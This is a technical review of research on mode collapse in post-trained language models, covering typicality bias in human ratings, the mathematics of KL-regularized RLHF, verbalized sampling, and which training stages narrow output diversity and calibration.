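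To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated model responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the usual model for preference data, in which the chance that response 1 beats response 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An extra standard deviation of typicality multiplied the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 and 1.47 respectively. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, the estimates of α were 0.46 and 0.49.

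The regressions adjust for correctness, but equally correct responses can still differ in usefulness, because one may be clearer or more complete. If base models also give clearer writing a higher probability, part of α measures quality rather than a preference for familiar text. Length, which the regressions don't adjust for, could have a similar effect. Typicality was measured as the average log-probability per token, and tokens usually become more predictable as a text goes on, so longer responses tend to score as more typical. Raters who liked fuller answers would then produce a positive α.

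A second test used five base models to measure the probability of responses in four preference datasets. The preferred response was the more probable one in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This is weaker evidence because the test didn't control for response quality, and the preferences in one dataset came from GPT-4 instead of people.

### How training sharpens the distribution

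In RLHF, training looks for the distribution π that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

*J*(π) = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. π_ref is often the model after supervised fine-tuning, but Zhang and colleagues treat it as the base model, so the same π_ref appears in both the reward and the penalty.

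The best π has a well-known formula, which takes three steps to derive. First, write *r*(*y*) as β log e^(*r*(*y*)/β) and combine the two sums:

*J*(π) = −β Σ π(*y*) log[π(*y*) / (π_ref(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β))].

Next, let *Z* be the sum of π_ref(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β) over all answers. Dividing by *Z* gives a proper probability distribution:

π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*.

Finally, substitute π\* into the first expression, which becomes

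*J*(π) = β log *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so *J* is highest when π equals π\*.

Now suppose the reward includes typicality bias. Since e^((α/β) log π_ref) is the same as π_ref to the power α/β, the optimum becomes

π\*(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*)^(1 + α/β) e^(*r*_true(*y*)/β).

For answers with the same true usefulness, the last factor is the same, so their probabilities are proportional to the base probabilities raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, γ is 5. For three equally good answers with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, raising each to the fifth power and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. The effective number of answers falls from 2.63 to 1.18. Sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.2 would have the same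 effect. Without the bias, γ is 1 and the three answers keep their base probabilities.

### Averages per token and whole answers

It would be a mistake to put the HelpSteer estimates straight into this formula. In the derivation, log π_ref(*y*) is the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over its tokens. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average per token. For an answer of *L* tokens, the average is the sum divided by *L*, so the fitted bias adds only (α/*L*) log π_ref(*y*) to the reward. The exponent then becomes

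γ = 1 + α/(β*L*).

The table shows the exponent for α = 0.57, assuming that β applies to rewards on the scale of the fitted model.

| Penalty strength β | One token | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 1.29 | 1.03 |
| 0.01 | 58 | 3.85 | 1.29 |
| 0.001 | 571 | 29.5 | 3.85 |

With β at 0.1, the uncorrected formula gives an exponent of 6.7. For a 200-token answer, the corrected exponent is 1.03, which is like lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.97 and would hardly reduce variety. When answers differ in length, each length has its own exponent, so no single γ describes the result.

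The HelpSteer test therefore supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Typicality bias could strongly narrow one-word answers, or longer ones if the penalty is very weak. With a moderate penalty, the measured bias is too small to explain why a model keeps writing the same long story. Even the estimate for one-word answers is an extrapolation, because α comes from ratings of ordinary chat responses.

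### Collapse without biased raters

The same formula for π\* offers a rival explanation that needs no bias in the raters. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the optimal probabilities of two answers. *Z* cancels, which leaves

π\*(*y*₁)/π\*(*y*₂) = [π_ref(*y*₁)/π_ref(*y*₂)] × e^((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/β).

The ratio between two answers' probabilities thus grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. Suppose that two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the answer with the higher reward becomes e^100, or about 10^43, times as likely as the other. With β that low, a slight error in the reward model is enough to remove a good answer.

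*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the same formula as a guarantee against collapse, because every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. This is correct, but the probability can be so low (10^−43, for example) that nobody will ever sample the answer.

If two answers have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and they keep their reference ratio whatever the value of β, so an unusual correct answer never becomes as likely as a common one. When both reward and reference probability differ, β determines which answer is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which the common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the rare one has 1.0 and −5.95. The two are equally likely when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13, and the rare answer is more likely when β is lower.

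Zhang and colleagues write that biased preference data would lead to mode collapse even with a perfect reward model and a perfect optimiser. GX-Chen and colleagues show that unbiased data can also cause it if rewards differ slightly and β is small. The two explanations are compatible, since typicality bias is itself a source of reward differences. However, typicality bias should make the base model's most probable answer dominate after training, whereas arbitrary reward differences could favour any answer.

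GX-Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment without raters. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1.0 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs converged on a single answer, usually 1, which the base model was already more likely to output. Collapse onto the base model's most likely answer therefore does not by itself show that raters were biased.

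Equal rewards should preserve the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so the formula explains why 2 did not catch up in this experiment. It explains why 2 disappeared only if the base model almost never gave it. The path training takes may matter here. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each answer's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the model gives 1 half the time, 2 in 30 per cent of runs and invalid text in the rest. The average reward is 0.8, so the logit for 1 grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the logit for 2 at 0.06. The gap between the two logits keeps widening for as long as invalid answers remain. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Sinha, Elango and Liu, likewise traces the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward,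 which the KL penalty only opposes.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use a different standard, under which a model should give each answer as often as people prefer it. If 51 per cent of raters prefer one of two answers, a model that maximises reward without a penalty always gives that answer, even though 49 per cent prefer the other.

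Adding the KL penalty does not solve this, because the reference model's biases carry over to the trained model. With β at 1, the optimal probability of each answer is proportional to its reference probability times the share of raters who prefer it. Suppose a model must recommend coffee or tea. The reference model recommends coffee 90 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of raters prefer tea. The products are 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for coffee and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for tea, so the trained model recommends tea only 21 per cent of the time. If the reference model never recommends tea, the trained model never will either. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case *preference collapse*, and it occurs even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly.

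For evidence, they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared their probabilities. One response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect length is responsible, since each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. But extreme ratios between texts are weak evidence about variety. A model can recommend tea most of the time even if it does so in a million different wordings, each much less probable than one short sentence about coffee.

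### Forward and reverse KL

Another explanation blames the kind of divergence that training minimises. For two distributions *q* and *p*,

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) log(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)),

and swapping them changes the result. If *p* is the target and *q* the model, KL(*p* ‖ *q*) is the *forward* KL and KL(*q* ‖ *p*) is the *reverse* KL. Suppose the target gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model always gives the first. The reverse KL is log(1/0.5), or 0.69. The forward KL is infinite, because the model never gives two answers that the target includes. Forward KL thus penalises missing answers heavily, while reverse KL mainly penalises answers that the target rarely gives.

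RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains that supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL. It also explains that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL towards the reward-adjusted distribution π\*, as the last step of the derivation above shows. Researchers often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", so reverse KL is a plausible cause of mode collapse.

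GX-Chen and colleagues object that these labels apply only when the model cannot represent the target. A single bell curve fitted to a two-peaked target settles on one peak under reverse KL and stretches across both under forward KL. But a model flexible enough to match both peaks will do so under either. If such a model collapses after successful training, the cause is the target π\*.

Replacing the usual penalty with a forward one, KL(π_ref ‖ π), does not simply make training mass-covering. It changes the optimum to

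π(*y*) = β π_ref(*y*)/(Λ − *r*(*y*)),

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Take two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and set β to 0.001. The forward penalty leaves the second answer with a probability of 0.5 per cent, far more than the 10^−43 or so under the usual penalty. The first answer still gets 99.5 per cent. If the rewards are equal, both penalties preserve the reference ratio.

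Some researchers dispute that the choice of divergence is secondary. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that alternatives to the mode-seeking reverse KL could prevent diversity loss when models train on tasks with checkable answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that GX-Chen and colleagues' assumption of a flexible model may fail, because a real network may be unable to represent π\* exactly. The paper makes the qualitative prediction that, among the distributions the network can represent, a small β favours the one with the most valid answers, even if it is much narrower than the reference model.

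### Training against the favourite

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks the most probable good answer under the reference model as an anchor, *z*. Every answer *y* whose reward reaches a chosen threshold then receives

*r*(*z*) + β(log π_ref(*z*) − log π_ref(*y*)).

Apart from a constant, this equals −β log π_ref(*y*). In Zhang and colleagues' notation, it is a typicality bias with α = −β. This is a preference for unfamiliar text just strong enough to make γ zero. Any probability raised to the power zero is 1, so all good answers become equally likely.

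In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced each number almost equally often. The gains were smaller when GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chat prompts. The average number of distinct answers was 4.01 before training, 3.88 and 3.96 with two standard methods, and 4.14 and 4.62 with two versions of MARA. MARA did not improve on the standard methods in a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning. Equal probabilities are the wrong target when answers should match a population in which some are more common than others.

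Xiao and colleagues instead remove the reference model from the penalty, so that the optimal probabilities depend only on the reward. The simplest version made OPT-1.3B produce meaningless text, because the reference model had kept it fluent. A second version restores the ordinary penalty for text to which the reference model assigns very low probability. It reduced the KL divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's by 29 per cent for Llama-2-7B and 41 per cent for OPT-1.3B. This comparison does not directly measure how closely the trained models match people's preferences.

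### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues change the prompt rather than the model. In *verbalized sampling*, the prompt requests, for example, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any prompt, so a request for one joke produces a single famous joke. A request for a distribution should produce several jokes, with probabilities that resemble what the model learned in pretraining.

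Their proof is weaker than this reasoning suggests. It assumes that the model always returns the same list, then shows that the list could reproduce the base distribution if it contained every answer with the correct probability. This shows that a suitable response exists, but not that a model will produce it. Meister and colleagues provide some independent support for the idea. They found that GPT-4 could state a distribution of opinions better than it could sample from one.

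The main experiments used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, and collected 30 texts per prompt with each method. In direct prompting, each text came from a separate request. Plain list prompting asked for five texts at a time, and standard verbalized sampling asked for five with probabilities. One variant of verbalized sampling asked the model to reason first, and another spread the requests over several turns of a conversation. The diversity score is 100 times one minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs of texts. For a smaller set of topics, people also rated pairs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

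| Task and measure | Direct | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, diversity score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, diversity score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, diversity score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The headline result, that verbalized sampling increases diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 times over direct prompting, comes from these scores. The increase over asking for a plain list is only 1.06 to 1.20 times. Asking for a list accounts for 89 per cent of the gain over direct prompting for jokes, 66 per cent for poems and 59 per cent for stories. Average quality, as scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell by about one point out of 100 for poems and jokes and by three for stories. Larger models gained more diversity than smaller ones.

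The diversity score also favours any method that uses lists. If a model returned the same five jokes in all six requests, only 75 of the 435 possible pairs of jokes would be identical. The score would still be high, even though a user who made one request a day would see the same five jokes every time.

This seems to have happened when Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state. With direct prompting, it answered "California" 95 times out of 100 and named only two states in all. With verbalized sampling, it gave 100 answers across five requests for 20 states each, naming California five times and 20 different states in all. If no list contained repeats, all five lists must have had the same 20 states, including California. Over 40 questions of this kind, direct prompting covered 10 per cent of the valid answers on average, a plain list 64 per cent and verbalized sampling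 67 per cent.

An independent test found no clear advantage for verbalized sampling over plain lists. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured coverage, the share of valid answers that a model gives, on a set of simple questions. When Llama 8B could give up to 100 answers, it covered 92.4 per cent with a plain request for all answers and 89.3 per cent with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For GPT-4o, the figures were 92.8 and 77.6 per cent. Part of the difference came from where the instructions were placed. When both requests were in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, verbalized sampling did better for both models.

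Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods on Tulu 3, a family of openly released models with a checkpoint for each stage of post-training. With direct prompting, the diversity score fell from 22.5 for the base model to 5.3 after DPO, while verbalized sampling kept it at about 15. The claim that verbalized sampling recovers 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity comes from dividing its score by the base model's. By the same calculation, direct prompting retains 24 per cent. Verbalized sampling recovered about 56 per cent of the diversity lost under direct prompting.

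### Whether the stated probabilities match people

More varied output is not necessarily closer to the variety in human answers. To check the stated probabilities, Zhang and colleagues asked models for all possible answers to "Name a US state" with a probability for each, then compared these with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence between the two was 0.14 for GPT-4.1 and 0.15 for Claude 4 Sonnet, compared with 0.44 for a list that gives all fifty states equal weight. The stated probabilities therefore partly reflect how often the states appear in web text. The test involved no people, so it does not show whether the probabilities also match the states people would name, and reporting bias is a reason to expect a difference.

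The closest comparison with a human population used PersuasionForGood, a set of conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate part of a two-dollar payment to charity. Models played the person being persuaded in 200 of them. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' donations with the human ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. The statistic averaged 0.42 across nine models with direct prompting and 0.32 with plain lists.

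Verbalized sampling scored 0.21 when the model chose how many replies to propose and a program picked one at random, and 0.27 when the model proposed five replies and the program picked one according to the probabilities the model stated. A small Llama model that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned on other conversations from the dataset scored 0.12. The average error for individual donors was $0.69 with direct prompting and only about $0.05 lower with either version of verbalized sampling. The method therefore improved the overall spread of donations but was not much better at predicting how much each person would give.

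In all nine models, picking replies at random came closer to the human distribution than picking them by probability. The two versions also differed in the number of replies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the probabilities. But it provides no evidence that weighting replies by their stated probabilities makes a simulated population more realistic.

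## Which stage of training narrows the answers

Studies comparing checkpoints from successive training stages have found that supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's answers as much as preference training does, depending on the training examples. Typicality bias acts through preference training, so if it were the main cause of mode collapse, models should lose most of their variety at that stage. An influential early report also attributed mode collapse to preference training, but OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model it examined.

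### A mistaken diagnosis

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a post-trained version. When asked "Are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied, in nearly the same words, that there is no one answer to the question. It often gave a single candidate for the next token a probability above 99 per cent. When the models were asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci's probabilities were fairly even, though slightly higher for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

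Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the replies, and at 1.9 they broke down into nonsense before they departed from the usual message. When janus altered words in the middle of a reply and let the model continue by greedy decoding, the last sentence often came out almost unchanged.

janus attributed all this to RLHF, then announced in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that OpenAI had trained the model in another way. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model answers that labellers had given the top score. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than under RLHF, and found cases where RLHF models had more varied output than base models.

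Human judgements may still have contributed, because labellers' scores decided which model answers entered the training data. Suppose a model tells coffee jokes and tea jokes equally often, and labellers give the top score to 60 per cent of the coffee jokes and 20 per cent of the tea jokes. Coffee jokes then make up 75 per cent of the selected examples, and a model that matches those examples will tell coffee jokes three times as often as tea jokes.

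RLHF can also narrow answers. janus cites an OpenAI experiment in which a model trained too hard against a reward model wrote its summaries to one template, with misspellings such as "postponees". In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk and colleagues found that in summarisation, RLHF reduced the variety among answers to the same prompt and made answers to different prompts more alike.

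### Three lines of training from one base model

To find out which stage narrows the answers, researchers need checkpoints from every stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras used 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model and 12 from three lines of post-training.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
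| Think | 2.3 million examples with written-out reasoning, from two AI models | 200,000 pairs | 105,000 prompts |
| Instruct | 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from a wider range of sources | 260,000 pairs | Same method as Think |
| RL-Zero | None | None | Six versions with different rewards or lengths of training |

Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Fine-tuning for the Instruct models starts from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, so the Instruct results may also reflect that earlier training.

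The 15 tasks cover summarising, programming, mathematics, answering factual questions, following instructions, writing stories and discussing contested topics. For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They removed any written-out reasoning, so the measures apply only to the final answers.

Their main measure, *semantic diversity* (D), is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers, like the score in the tests of verbalized sampling. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine between their vectors. D is 0 if all the answers have the same vector and 1 if they are unrelated. The *Vendi score* uses the same similarities to estimate the effective number of distinct answers. It is e^*H*, where *H* = −Σ λ ln λ and the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided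 by 16, the number of answers. Suppose the answers form two groups of eight, identical within each group and unrelated across groups. Two eigenvalues are then 1/2 and the rest are 0, so the Vendi score is 2. Of the 120 pairs, 64 join answers from different groups, so D is 64/120, or 0.53.

A third measure counts distinct sequences of one to five tokens and adjusts for length. The fourth uses a classifier to detect whether answers imply or contradict one another.

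### Losses at each stage

The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of diversity happened during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the SFT examples cover a narrow range of answers because they came from only two AI models with related training histories. Cross-entropy loss rewards matching the examples, so a model that fits them well also gives a narrow range of answers.

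The Instruct figure of −38 is relative to the base model, but fine-tuning began at the Think checkpoint, which had kept only 38 per cent of the base model's diversity. Fine-tuning on the broader Instruct data raised that to 62 per cent. SFT therefore narrowed the answers in one case and widened them in the other, which is good evidence that its effect depends on the training examples. This does not show how much diversity a base model would lose if developers trained it directly on the Instruct data.

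On average, DPO removed much more diversity from the Instruct line, which had more left before that stage, but the effect varied widely between tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO cut diversity by 63 per cent of the base level on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what programs do. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised it by 21 per cent, and reinforcement learning then removed 37 per cent.

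The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety, but many of them changed little in quality. On GSM8K they answered 50 to 61 per cent of problems correctly on the first try, compared with 56 per cent for the base model, 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time. The RL-Zero results show that reinforcement learning need not cause collapse, but they do not show that it would preserve variety while making a model as capable as Think.

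The study covers one model family at one size. Its Think and Instruct lines differ in the breadth of their data, but they also start from different checkpoints, and only one includes written-out reasoning. The shared decoding settings gave the base model about 11 per cent less semantic diversity than its developers' recommended settings, a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.7. The study therefore slightly understates the loss from the base model's usual level, though this effect is small beside a loss of 62 per cent. The comparison includes no human population, so the results show how far the answers narrowed but not whether they moved away from the spread of human answers.

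### Different words for the same content

Post-training narrowed the range of meanings more than the range of wording. In the Think model's stories, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while the measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The effective number of stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6 out of 16, although an AI judge preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's 97 per cent of the time.

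Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models express the same content in varied words. The rise in distinct sequences probably overstates how varied the words are. The measure pools all 16 stories, so repetition within one story lowers the score as much as repetition between stories. If the base model often got stuck repeating a sentence, its score would be low even if its stories had different plots, and training that stopped the loops would raise the score.

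Semantic diversity can also miss disagreement. "Coffee is good for you" and "Coffee is bad for you" share a subject and most of their words, so their vectors may be close. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, Think and Instruct each kept only 22 per cent of the base model's semantic diversity. But on the classifier's scale, where a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreements, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. The Think model still took conflicting positions, but in similar language. The classifier's score does not distinguish a real range of opinion from inconsistency.

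### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones

Some of the lost variety is mistakes. If a base model gives five different wrong answers to a sum and training removes them all, its answers become less diverse and more useful. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured diversity among correct answers only, on six tasks with checkable results. Dividing the loss among correct answers by the loss among all answers gives the share of the loss that removing mistakes cannot explain. The last column of the table shows this share, calculated from their results for the final Instruct model.

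| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers, base to Instruct | Share not explained by removing mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
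| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

For MBPP, the paper's text gives the share of the loss due to narrowing among correct answers as 38 per cent, but its measurements give 62. Removing mistakes accounts for the other 38 per cent, so the text seems to have the two figures reversed. Most of the loss on five of the six tasks was therefore a narrowing among correct answers. These shares are approximate because the measure needs at least two correct answers to a prompt. The base model produces them less often, so the two models are not compared on exactly the same problems.

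The narrowing makes it less useful to draw several answers and keep the best or the most common. On GSM8K, the base model was right on 56 per cent of problems with one answer and 80 per cent with a majority vote over 16. Think improved only from 93.0 to 93.4 per cent. At least one of the base model's 16 answers was right on 95 per cent of the problems, so it could already solve most of them, though unreliably. A majority vote can also make results worse when a model's most common answer is wrong. It lowered every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

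### How much a different prompt recovers

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think models give similar answers because they reason in similar ways before answering. They inserted an empty reasoning section, so the models had to answer at once. They report that this recovered no diversity on any task, and conclude that the loss is built into the weights and that changes at inference alone cannot fix it.

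Their own measurements contradict the first claim for summaries. The table compares the final Think model with and without reasoning. The win rate is how often an AI judge preferred the model's summary to a reference summary.

| Summarisation task | Base diversity | Think, with reasoning | Think, without reasoning | Win rate, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (Reddit posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% and 13% |
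| CNN/DailyMail | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% and 50% |
| XSum | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% and 74% |

Without reasoning, the model recovered 84 per cent of the lost diversity on TL;DR, 69 per cent on CNN/DailyMail and 21 per cent on XSum. The summaries were much worse, so some of the added variety probably came from errors. On most other tasks, diversity changed little or fell. The test therefore supports the weaker conclusion that leaving out the reasoning is not a good way to restore variety.

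It does not support the broader claim about inference, because the researchers tested only one change to the prompt, switching reasoning off. In the experiments on Tulu 3, verbalized sampling recovered about half of the diversity lost under direct prompting. janus also found that text-davinci-002 gave fairly even random numbers when the prompt had it imitate a Python interpreter. The models could evidently still give the other answers under a suitable prompt.

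But prompts have not removed the whole gap. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote stories that began "Once upon a time", and a second model labelled features such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. The researchers measured the entropy of the labels. Asking for ideas before the story, or for several stories in one context, raised the entropy for the tuned models, but it stayed below that of the base models.

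Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. In Springer and colleagues' own SFT experiments, models that fit the fine-tuning data more closely gave less varied answers, and adding fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. A larger model can fit narrow examples more closely, which would explain why tuning reduces its variety more.

### Numbers, games and poems

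*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters against post-trained versions, including the Tulu 3 checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Each model generated 1,500 random integers from 0 to 10. The base models came fairly close to an even spread, with a slight preference for 7. The post-trained models chose 7 far more often and deviated from an even spread roughly ten times as much or more. Of the post-trained models, the SFT version deviated least.

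When the models wrote ten numbers in one answer, they used the different numbers more evenly, partly because the post-trained models avoided repeats. Ten random draws from 11 numbers contain about three repeats on average. Sequences from the base models also had three repeats most often, while those from the post-trained models usually had none. People also favor 7 and avoid repeats, so answers that are poor random numbers can still resemble human ones.

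West and Potts then had the models play games in which predictable players lose. In rock paper scissors, the opponent could read the model's probabilities and always played the move that beat its most likely choice. In hide and seek, the opponent searched the most likely of the hiding places. The scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
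|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| After SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| After DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

SFT lowered scores more than DPO did in hide and seek, but DPO lowered them more in rock paper scissors. The last stage changed the scores by about five points at most. These results match the Olmo 3 study in one respect, as both show that SFT and DPO can each make a model more predictable and that neither is always the main cause.

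In a small test, people compared four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter models on four topics, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics and never the most pleasant. Overall preference correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. These correlations are rough because there were only 15 poems per topic, but they suggest that training on raters' preferences would do little to reward originality.

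### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared the spread of a model's answers to factual questions with how often the model was right. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. A model's confidence is the share of samples in the largest group. The model is *semantically calibrated* if the answer in that group is correct as often as the confidence implies, for example on 70 per cent of the questions where the confidence is 70 per cent.

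Pretraining gives no explicit reward for this, but Nakkiran and colleagues explain how it can arise. Suppose that on questions where a model's confidence is 70 per cent, the leading answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. If we count only whether the leading answer is right, the average loss is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696.

Lowering the probabilities of all wordings of the leading answer until they total 60 per cent reduces the loss to 0.673. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. Their argument extends one by Kalai and colleagues from whole texts to groups of texts with the same meaning.

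An adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. This is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but not for one that requires a long calculation. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but makes no such prediction when they reason first or after training with other objectives.

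More than 650 experiments on models from several families largely confirmed this. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated regardless of size, while post-trained models were often overconfident. Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was nearly always right, but too few samples gave that answer.

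Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version after SFT and another after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. SFT uses cross-entropy loss, which should still encourage calibration if the examples suit the questions. DPO uses a different objective that gives no incentive for calibration.

This does not conflict with the large SFT losses in the Think line. Most factual questions have one right answer, and calibration concerns how often the model gives it. A model may be well calibrated on questions about capital cities and still set every story in the same village because its fine-tuning examples did. SFT can therefore narrow answers by training the model to match narrow examples. Preference training can also narrow them, even though it has no distribution for the model to match.

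### Two ways to train for variety

Springer and colleagues try to stop SFT from passing on the narrow content of its examples. They divide the choice of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* into two steps. The model chooses *z*, the content, and then writes a text with that content:

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *R*(*z* | *x*) *Q*(*y* | *x*, *z*), where the sum runs over all *z*.

*R* describes which contents occur, and *Q* how the model writes about them. Suppose a third of the stories in the pretraining data take place in cities, a third in forests and a third at sea, but 90 per cent of the fine-tuning stories take place in forests. Ordinary SFT changes both *R* and *Q*, so the model learns to write better stories but also to set most of them in forests. The aim is to improve *Q* and leave *R* unchanged.

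*Annotation-anchored training* does this by making *z* a piece of text. During pretraining, each document follows a short description of its topic, domain, events and named people. The SFT examples also have descriptions, but the loss excludes those tokens, so the model learns to write an answer that fits a given description without learning which descriptions the fine-tuning data favour. In use, the model samples a description and then writes the answer.

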